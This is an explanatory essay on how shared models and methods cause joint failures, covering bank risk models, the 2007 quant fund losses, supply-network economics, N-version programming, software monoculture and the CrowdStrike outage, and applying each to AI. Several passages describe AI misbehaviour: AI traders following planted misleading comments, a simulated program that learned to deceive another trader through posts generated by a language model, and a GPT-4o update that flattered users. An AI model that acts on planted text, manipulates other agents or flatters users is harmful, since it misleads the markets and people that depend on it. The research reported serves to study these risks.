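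Hurried sales are more dangerous when banks are similar, because more of them own what the first one is selling. Before the crisis, according to Haldane and May, banks had come to rely on the same sources of funding and the same complex securities. They also managed the risks with the same value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on a bad day. Haldane and May concluded that "homogeneity bred fragility". The shared models are the closest parallel to AI, since the banks using them had a common way of judging risk as well as common assets.

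*Nature* published two responses with the paper. Neil Johnson, a physicist, objected in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* that a tiny change in the assumptions of such a model can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Financial links, unlike those in a standard food web, can also change at the click of a mouse. He wanted the model rigorously and statistically tested against market data before anyone based policy on it, and asked whether readers would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. Thomas Lux, an economist, argued that the structural similarities were worth taking seriously because regulators had looked at banks one at a time and neglected how they affect one another. He agreed that existing models covered only part of the real network.

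Johnson's objection seems strong against any precise recommendation about how banks should be linked. It is weaker against the two-bank example, which relies only on probability and doesn't depend on ecology. Haldane and May themselves noted that ecosystems are the survivors of a long evolution, while governments rescue large banks, so finance has often favoured "survival of the fattest".

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

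Haldane and May contrasted the big banks with the largest hedge funds (lightly regulated private investment funds), which had more room to differ from one another and had come through the crisis in better shape. Yet one of the clearest examples of the danger of similarity came from a group of hedge funds called "quant" funds, which use statistical models to choose shares. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against an equal amount of shares rated as expensive, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

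In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds reported losses of 5 to 30 per cent so far that month. The American stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, when the trouble was already serious, and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on those days.

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, because the funds kept their portfolios secret. Each day the strategy bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. Without borrowed money, it lost 6.85 per cent from 7 to 9 August, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its returns the previous year. On 10 August it regained 5.92 per cent. The rebound suggests that somebody had been forced to trade, because the prospects of hundreds of companies are unlikely to have changed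 and then changed back within a week.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and the purchases it made to close its bets pushed up the prices of shares those funds were betting against. The similar funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Many of them therefore missed part of the recovery on the Friday. In a follow-up also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to identify two bursts of selling, which began on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. The second lasted until 1 pm. They also found signs that market-makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing money on 8 August.

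These funds were well diversified by Markowitz's standard, since each typically held several hundred positions. They could be exposed to the same forced sale without owning or lending to one another. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most, and they overlapped because their managers had used similar methods. Khandani and Lo quote a bank analyst who concluded that quants had been "creating our own contagion", which their risk models had left out.

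The funds had come to make similar trades because those trades had been profitable. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13 per cent in 2007. As competition reduced their profits, funds borrowed more to maintain the returns that investors expected, which also made losses larger. The same strategy was barely affected in August 1998, when a Russian default caused turmoil in bond markets.

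This account rests on simulations and market prices rather than the funds' own books, and Khandani and Lo call it tentative. If it is right, a shared method can cause joint losses even when no model crashes or contains an error. The same could happen outside finance wherever users compete for something scarce. If a drug runs short and a widely used AI model recommends the same sensible substitute to every hospital, the substitute could run out within days, even though the advice was right for each hospital on its own.

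### Why nobody pays for the similarity they add

Suppose two banks each choose a model for judging loans. The best model fails badly in 4 per cent of years and a slightly worse one in 5 per cent, and the two models fail independently. A failure costs each bank using that model £100 million. If both banks are hit in the same year, the public loses another £100 million because businesses cannot borrow elsewhere.

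If both banks use the best model, they fail together in 4 per cent of years. The expected cost is £8 million a year for the banks and £4 million for the public, or £12 million in all. If one bank switches to the other model, joint failures fall to 0.2 per cent of years (0.04 × 0.05). The banks' expected cost rises to £9 million, but the public's falls to £0.2 million, so the total is £9.2 million. Society would save £2.8 million a year, but the bank that switched would lose £1 million, so neither bank has a reason to switch.

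Economists call the public's loss an externality because it falls on people other than those who make the decision. The first bank to adopt a model does not make banks more alike, but each later one increases the danger for everyone already using it. The model's price does not normally reflect this added danger.

Using a different model helps only if it is nearly as good. If the second model went wrong in 8 per cent of years, the total would be £12.3 million and both banks should use the best one. The saving also depends on the two models failing independently, which a bank can't confirm just by checking that different companies made them.

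Banks have some reason to differ from their rivals, because a bank that stays healthy while others fail can buy their business cheaply. But a government is more likely to rescue ten failing banks than one, and a manager can more easily defend a mistake that every competitor also made. Overall, these incentives probably favour similarity, though nobody seems to have measured the balance for AI models.

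Cecchetti and colleagues identify a further danger when users discover a shared flaw. People quickly abandon algorithms that make mistakes, so institutions could all reverse their model-based decisions at once. In markets, that could mean another rush of sales like the one in August 2007. By contrast, a hospital that stopped trusting its note-taking tool would go back to typing, which is slower but does not make other hospitals' notes any worse.

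### Do more capable AI traders behave more alike?

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 appear to disagree about how AI investors would behave together. In the more worrying set, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, along with recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and removed the part that the price gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

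Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Depending on the measure of capability, the statistical model explained 47.5 or 58 per cent of the variation between pairs. Having the same provider made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Because the remainders were positively correlated, averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. By that measure, averaging a very large number of such models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even lower estimate, in which ten AI models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

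The link with capability should be treated as preliminary for several reasons. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect the result. Ross and colleagues list eight models in their panel experiments, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to show that changing provider does not help. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026, including one with three billion parameters. The remainders also include any sensible response to price trends or analysts' views, so similar remainders are not necessarily similar mistakes.

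Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one share, with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each run used copies of one model. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced the random ones. With only AI traders, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1. The traders' agreement helped here because they agreed on roughly the right value.

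In the last experiment, every trader received eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the price was still 100 when the true value jumped to 120, a trader who believed the comments would value the share at about 92 to 96 and sell when it should have bought. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Only 42 per cent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were harmless.

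This shows that AI traders can go from stabilising a market to destabilising it when they share bad information. It is less clear how much the shared model contributed. The comments instructed the traders to use the lower estimate, and any group that obeyed, human or AI, would have made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues did not test human traders for comparison or put different models into the same market, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a mixture of models would have done better.

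Somebody might also plant such comments on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed, which raised the program's profit by about 50 per cent.

### AI investors in a run on a fund

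The more reassuring results come from *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin. It uses a game about withdrawing money from an investment fund to compare language models with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to pay. The fund fails if the economy is very weak, whatever its investors do, and survives if the economy is very strong, even if they all leave. In between, the fund survives only if enough of them stay.

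The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the economy was strong enough to make withdrawing pointless. Suppose staying pays £120 in 19 cases out of 20 and nothing in the other, for an average of £114, while leaving always pays £100. A program that loses everything on an early attempt may lower its estimate of staying so far that it stops trying it, and then it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

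The language models never withdrew when the economy was strong. When it was in the middle range, some withdrew and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Under economic theory, two outcomes are consistent in that range, because it makes sense to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. The models' written reasoning contained different predictions about what the others would do.

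In this game, a group that makes varied choices could still bring the fund down, because the best result in the middle range is for everyone to stay. But language models were less prone to extreme runs than Q-learning, and copies of the same model did not always act together.

### What could reconcile the two experiments?

The most likely explanation is that language models make similar choices when their information favors one option and different choices when it does not. Ross and colleagues' traders could see a price and an estimate of the true value, which gave them a good reason to buy or sell. Anand and colleagues' investors had no comparable information in the middle range. When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate private information about the economy, the models formed more similar beliefs and took the same action. The Q-learning investors did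 not respond to this information.

Research on herding fits this explanation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* contrasts Hansen and Lee's experiments, in which language models seldom followed the crowd, with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that the researchers gave them. A model might ignore what other traders do but still rely on the text it is given. If so, a false report that reaches every trader would be more dangerous than traders copying one another.

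The experiments also measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model, which removes much of the randomness that made Anand and colleagues' investors disagree. If a model withdraws 60 per cent of the time, two copies will often disagree, but about 600 out of 1,000 copies will withdraw. If an update raises the figure to 90 per cent, about 900 will. Disagreement between copies therefore offers little protection against a change in the tendency they share.

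Mixing different models might help more, but *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that it could make markets less stable. It argues that earlier simulated markets may have been calm because the AI traders lacked variety, and that different kinds of agent may unsettle prices as they adapt to one another. A better test would put models from several companies in the same market and give the false comments to only some of them, with human traders in a separate market for comparison. Nobody knows yet which pattern is more common in real trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study applying the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

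## How much would other sectors lose if one model failed?

If one AI model failed, other sectors would lose little as long as their staff could work without it or switch to another model. If staff could do neither, those sectors could lose far more than they pay for the model. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the whole economy, but economists have studied the same question for oil, electricity and other inputs that almost every industry uses.

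### Why economists expected shocks to cancel

Macroeconomists long assumed that trouble in one sector hardly affects total output. Robert Lucas argued in 1977 that good and bad shocks to many separate sectors would average out. If output growth in each of n equal-sized, independent sectors has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of total output growth is only σ/√n.

In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed that shocks to individual sectors can fail to average out when sectors buy from one another. They recall that in November 2008 the chief executive of Ford asked the US government to support his rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that he expected either rival's collapse to disrupt Ford's production within days.

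In their simplest example, a star-shaped economy, one sector supplies all the others. Put a model provider at the centre, and let h be the share of every sector's costs that goes to it, with labour making up the rest. Each sector's own luck then has a weight of (1 − h)/n in total output, and the provider's luck has an extra weight of h. The standard deviation of total output is

σ√[(h + (1 − h)/n)² + (n − 1)((1 − h)/n)²]

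As n grows, every term except h shrinks towards zero, so the standard deviation settles at hσ. With σ = 10 per cent, the results are:

| Number of sectors | No central supplier | Provider gets 2% of costs | Provider gets 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.02% | 5.07% |
| 400 | 0.50% | 0.54% | 5.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.22% | 5.00% |

A provider that receives half of all costs dominates the economy no matter how many sectors it is divided into. If the share is 2 per cent, which is probably still a high estimate for an AI provider today, the provider makes little difference until the number of sectors is very large.

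The American economy is somewhere between these extremes. Acemoglu and colleagues inferred from the trade between several hundred industries in 1997 that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n<sup>0.15</sup>, where n is the number of sectors. A hundred times as many sectors would therefore at most halve the volatility, whereas it would fall to a tenth if the sectors were independent.

The loss would depend partly on indirect suppliers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two economies whose suppliers have the same numbers of direct customers. Volatility never averages out in the economy where the large suppliers all buy from one firm, but it can in the other. Medical software vendors that all pay the same model provider would resemble the economy with the shared supplier.

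### What a small disruption costs

In the star-shaped economy, a provider appears only as important as its share of costs. A 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten gives a similar answer for small disruptions in general. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that the percentage change in total output equals the supplier's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by the percentage change in its efficiency.

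Suppose an AI provider has sales of $60 billion a year in an economy with an annual output of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States. The provider's sales equal 0.2 per cent of that output. If the provider becomes 1 per cent less efficient, the economy loses 0.002 per cent of its output, or $600 million a year.

The supply network does not appear in this calculation because firms buy an input until a little more of it would be worth only its price. The price therefore already measures how much they would lose from having slightly less of it.

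The theorem assumes perfect competition, which is doubtful for AI. Baqaee and his co-authors found that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1 per cent of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by about 0.3 per cent. Under perfect competition, they would not have risen. If AI users also get more from their suppliers than they pay for, a provider's sales understate how much those users would lose without it.

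### Why electricity matters more than Walmart

A more serious limit is that Hulten's theorem covers only small disruptions. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4 per cent of American GDP. The theorem implies that an equal setback to either should do equal harm. But if Walmart closed half its shops, people could buy most of the same goods elsewhere, while losing half the electricity supply would disrupt nearly every business.

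The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another. In the version of their model where every industry uses energy and nobody can quickly produce more of it, output as a share of its normal level is

Y = [(1 − s) + sA<sup>(θ−1)/θ</sup>]<sup>θ/(θ−1)</sup>

Here s is energy's normal share of GDP and A is the fraction of the supply that remains. When θ is exactly 1, the formula becomes A<sup>s</sup>. With s = 4 per cent, the losses are:

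| Elasticity of substitution (θ) | Loss if supply falls by 1% | Loss if supply falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 29% |

Hulten's theorem works well for the small cut in every row. For the large cut, the loss ranges from 2.7 to 29 per cent across the rows, even though the input's share of GDP is the same. An economist could not tell from minor price changes or brief glitches which row an input belongs in.

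The oil shortages of the 1970s are a real case. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 per cent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Multiplying this by oil's original 1.8 per cent share of world GDP gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of GDP. But buyers could not easily do without oil, so its price rose sharply and its share grew to 7.6 per cent. Using the average of the two shares instead gives an estimated loss of 0.61 per cent, nearly three times as much.

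AI users' spending could provide a similar test. If a large provider withdrew its models and customers began paying much more for the remaining ones, that would suggest they could not easily do without AI.

When replacements are scarce, extreme losses can also occur without a shock that hits every sector at once. Baqaee and Farhi simulated an American economy in which each sector had independent shocks, equally likely to be good or bad. Total output still fell sharply more often than it rose sharply, because a bottleneck in one industry held others back much more than an unusually good year in that industry helped them.

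The loss should be smaller than with electricity, partly because rival AI providers sell similar products. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole sectors are usually hard to replace but firms within a sector are usually easy to replace, which softens the effect of one firm's failure. The failure of a single AI provider should therefore be more like the Walmart case, provided its rivals have enough spare capacity, while the failure of all the leading providers at once would be more like a power cut.

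The other difference is that most organisations did the same work without language models only a few years ago. For any θ of 1 or below, the formula gives zero output when the input disappears. That is wrong for AI today, since a hospital could go back to typing its notes. The formula would be more accurate if hospitals lost the staff and skills to do that.

### What decides whether work slows or stops?

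*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) simulated the failure of individual firms in several countries' supply networks. Most failures barely affected total output when firms could partly replace a missing input, but the damage spread much further when they could not, because the lack of one essential input could leave a firm idle. Firms' ability to replace inputs made more difference than how the firms were connected.

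There is no standard measure of how easily an AI model can be replaced. *The AI Resilience Gap* suggests scoring each dependency by the effort and time needed to replace it, but leaves developing the score to future work. How easily a model can be replaced for a given task depends mainly on whether people can still do the work, whether the organisation has tested another model, and how long the work can wait.

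Human backup depends on the number of staff as well as their skill. Suppose a bank once had 50 analysts who each cleared 20 fraud alerts a day, for a total of 1,000. With a model's help, ten analysts now clear the same number. If the model fails, they can clear only 200 a day, even if they work as fast as before. If lack of practice has cut their speed by a quarter, they can clear only 150. Most of the bank's lost capacity comes from having 40 fewer analysts.

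Evidence on skills is mixed. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. They put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. All ten thought using the models had held back their skills, and a junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also understood their work better when they did it themselves.

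The group was small and mostly students, and they could plan ahead. One would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due. The study also relied on what people said about their skills rather than testing them.

By contrast, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions. This is reassuring about the workers who remain, but it would not help a company that had used the assistant to halve its staff.

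Programmers are now often reluctant to work without AI, but that doesn't show that they couldn't. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, abandoned an experimental design because too many developers refused to take part unless they could use AI for every task. METR (2026) thinks shorter experiments, and possibly higher pay, would get more developers to comply.

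How much output other sectors would lose depends on how output is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that successive AI tools had raised the number of changes programmers made to their code by 180 per cent, but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. If losing the tools simply reversed those gains, code changes would fall by 64 per cent and releases by 23 per cent. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, so the 23 per cent figure is the better guide to economic loss.

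Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in software at 0.25, so each is a poor replacement for the other. The figure may not apply to a complete loss of AI, because it comes from a period when programmers were gaining AI tools.

A firm with a tested second model can avoid most of the loss, even if that model is less capable. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined public code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the company upgraded the underlying models. If the result in its title holds more widely, a firm that must return to last year's model may lose less than benchmark scores suggest. The older model helps only if it is still available, and a withdrawal or provider-wide outage may make both models unavailable.

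### An hour, a month and a year

An hour-long outage mostly delays work. On 29 September 2026, for example, Claude's apps and API began returning errors at 10 am New York time, and most services recovered within an hour. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) says some messages from that hour may not have been saved, but does not estimate customers' losses.

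Stock trading is one of the few areas where the effect of an AI outage has been measured. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, describes a study by Lin Pengkai and colleagues of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, which lasted two hours on average. American trading volume fell about 10 per cent below its usual level, but the marked decline began only about half an hour into an outage. This delay suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. Volume fell most for companies that had just released news, when investors had more to read and less time to read it. But postponing a trade does not in itself reduce output, so the economic damage was probably much smaller than 10 per cent.

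The nearest precedent for losing a model for a month is Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal and found that the ban reduced coding activity by 6.4 per cent. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages. Kreitmeir and Raschky had earlier found no significant overall effect in the first four days, perhaps because people can put off work for a few days but not for a month.

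The 6.4 per cent loss is an average over all programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it, the average user lost about 26 per cent. Programmers rely on AI for much more of their work now than they did in 2023, so a ban today would probably cause a larger loss, unless they could switch to another model.

A wrong answer that nobody notices for a year doesn't slow the work, so the losses grow until somebody finds the mistake and repairs the damage.

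A rough calculation can compare the three. It uses the same $30 trillion economy, with 2,000 working hours a year, and assumes that a tenth of output comes from work that uses the failed model.

| Event | Further assumptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One hour's outage | The work slows by 20%; people later make up three-quarters of the loss | $75 million |
| One month's withdrawal, good backup | Half the work moves to another model at once; the rest slows by 20% | $25 billion |
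| One month's withdrawal, poor backup | No work can move to another model; 80% of it stops | $200 billion |
| Error found after a year | 0.1% of the work is wrong; each mistake costs five times the value of the work | $15 billion |

These figures are guesses, useful only for orders of magnitude. If the model supports a twentieth of output instead of a tenth, every loss halves. The estimated losses from slower work may also be too high, because saving time does not always increase output. In a survey of AI users, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.008 between the time people saved and the change in how much they produced.

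The calculation leaves out injuries, deaths and contagion, such as firms that have to stop because a supplier has stopped. The 80 per cent figure in the poor-backup case comes from extending to every user of the model the example of the bank, where only ten of 50 analysts remain. Few organisations have cut their staff that far, so this row describes a possible future more than the present.

Even so, the rows differ enough to be informative. The one undetected error costs as much as 200 hour-long outages. With poor backup, the month-long withdrawal costs eight times as much, or about 0.7 per cent of a year's output. That is similar to Baqaee and Farhi's estimate for the oil shocks, although the oil shortage lasted for years.

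A backup does much less to limit the cost of the error, because nobody knows they need it. Finding the error after a week instead of a year would cut the loss from $15 billion to about $300 million. A second model could help find the error, but only if someone compares the two models' answers and the second has not made the same mistake.

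## Did separately written software fail independently?

When researchers tested separately written programs in the 1980s, the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, although combining several of them still made failures rarer. Engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, much as a hospital might hope that a second AI model will catch the first one's errors.

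N-version programming dates from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to one another. All the versions then run on the same input, and the system uses the answer most of them give.

Suppose three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, so p = 0.001. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

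That is three runs in a million, over 300 times better than a single version. Suppose instead that a tenth of each version's failures come from inputs that make all three fail. The vote then fails in at least 100 runs in a million, which is still about ten times better than one version but more than 30 times worse than predicted.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200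 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, compared with less than one expected under independence. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the result was 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

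Programs failed on the same inputs even when the students who wrote them were far apart. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 times the first program failed too. The specification did not cause the mistake, because it only required programs to check whether the points were in line.

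### The critics' replies

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on a casual programming process. They pointed to their own six-version study, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input.

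They also cited a 20-version NASA experiment whose team included one of the critics and used a method close to the critics' own. That team also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that a stricter process would have solved the problem.

Another objection was that a system fails dangerously only if the versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on what the system controls. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed, which is safe for a train, but a flight control system has to produce an answer while the aircraft is in the air.

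Voting among three versions did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from 700 in a million for one version to about 40 in a million for three, though it would have fallen to about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

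Airbus used separately written versions of the software in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes affect every version in the same way.

### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Some inputs are harder for programs to handle correctly than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this variation in difficulty alone makes failures of separately written programs coincide, even if the teams never communicate.

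Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. For any one input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. Independence predicts p² alone, so it holds only if every input is equally hard.

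Suppose 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes a tenth of programs to fail. A program picked at random then fails once in 1,000 runs on average. Two programs picked at random fail together 100 times in a million runs, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.1. At that correlation, a thousand firms spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

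Using more versions can partly make up for this lack of independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, it takes 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, when five would be enough if the versions failed independently. But if more than half of the programs fail on an input, voting raises the chance of a wrong answer compared with using a single program. If 60 per cent fail, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a vote of 21 more than 80 per cent.

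Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must also use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and the chance that both programs fail is

p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

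The covariance is positive if the two methods struggle with the same inputs, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. With the same numbers as before, the results are:

| Inputs that are hard for each method | Joint failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| The same 1% for both | 100 |
| 1% each, half of them shared | 50 |
| 1% each, none shared | 0 |
| All inputs equally hard for both | 1 |

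Versions developed with different methods can therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent, at least in theory. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming this for a real system. They also warn that one method may produce software so much less reliable than the other that using the better method for both versions would be safer. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods for systems that take a vote among three versions.

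Engineers have to measure the dependence, which is hard when failures are rare. To be 99 per cent confident that two programs fail together no more than once in a million runs, engineers would need about 4.6 million runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

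### Would more operating systems have stopped the worms?

N-version programming was meant to protect against accidental mistakes, whereas the dispute over Microsoft that began in 2003 was about attackers. Geer and colleagues cited figures that put Windows at 94 per cent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda could spread without much information about their targets, because nearly all had the same weaknesses. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to act against Windows' dominance, which they thought Microsoft maintained by making its products hard to replace.

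Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, noted that popular software attracts more attackers and helps infections spread. A second operating system may do little to stop the spread. If an infected computer tries to enter 1,000 others before someone cleans it, and half of them run a different system, 500 are still open to attack, so the outbreak slows but doesn't die out. Users of the second system would still be safe unless attackers wrote another worm for it. Schneier, looking back on the report he had helped to write, concluded that two systems were little better than one, because the diversity that protects potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties.

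Birman and Schneider's answer came out of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone |
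| Technology | Flaws in the program itself | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere |
| Trust | One computer's misplaced trust in another | Does not solve the problem; the network needs a safer design |

The report recommended the identical computers because its experts believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easily exploited configuration mistakes were gone. They recommended artificial diversity as a defense against technology attacks. Each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently in memory, so an attack that relies on something being in a particular place usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

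That is a real improvement for protecting secrets, but less of one for a hospital that needs its computers to keep running. It also wouldn't have helped the students who forgot about 180 degrees, because rearranging a program in memory doesn't change its logic.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a security product caused the kind of joint failure that Geer and colleagues had feared an attacker would cause. CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions. The file required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because Falcon ran in the innermost part of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic check should have caught the mismatch but failed to because of a separate fault.

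CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Repairs took much longer than the withdrawal because many computers crashed on every restart, before they could download a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July.

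A mix of operating systems would have helped here, since Falcon's users on Apple and Linux computers had no trouble. Few computers were affected, but the damage was great, partly because large organisations with urgent work were among Falcon's most likely buyers.

A staged release, which sends an update to a few users first, would have limited the damage even if everyone ran the same software. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program but sent these data files to everyone at once. If it had started with 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the crashes were obvious enough for the company to stop the release. It later adopted staged releases for such files. A staged release would have been less effective against the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because users in a small trial had liked the update.

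### Which lessons apply to trained models?

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to AI models almost unchanged if θ(x) is the share of models that answer request x wrongly. If some requests are harder than others, models that different companies build separately will tend to fail on the same requests. Measuring how strong this tendency is requires testing the models themselves.

The students' programs failed where the geometry was tricky, but a model may also fail because its training data are wrong or missing. If the recommended dose of a drug has changed but most web pages still give the old one, most models might give the wrong dose, even though a pharmacist could easily look up the right one. A vote among the models would then make the error more likely, as it does for any input on which more than half of the programs fail.

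For models, Littlewood and Miller's advice to vary the method would therefore include varying the training data. Two models from rival companies that were trained on the same pages may be less useful together than two from one company that were trained on different sources. A developer could also give one of the models access to an up-to-date list of doses.

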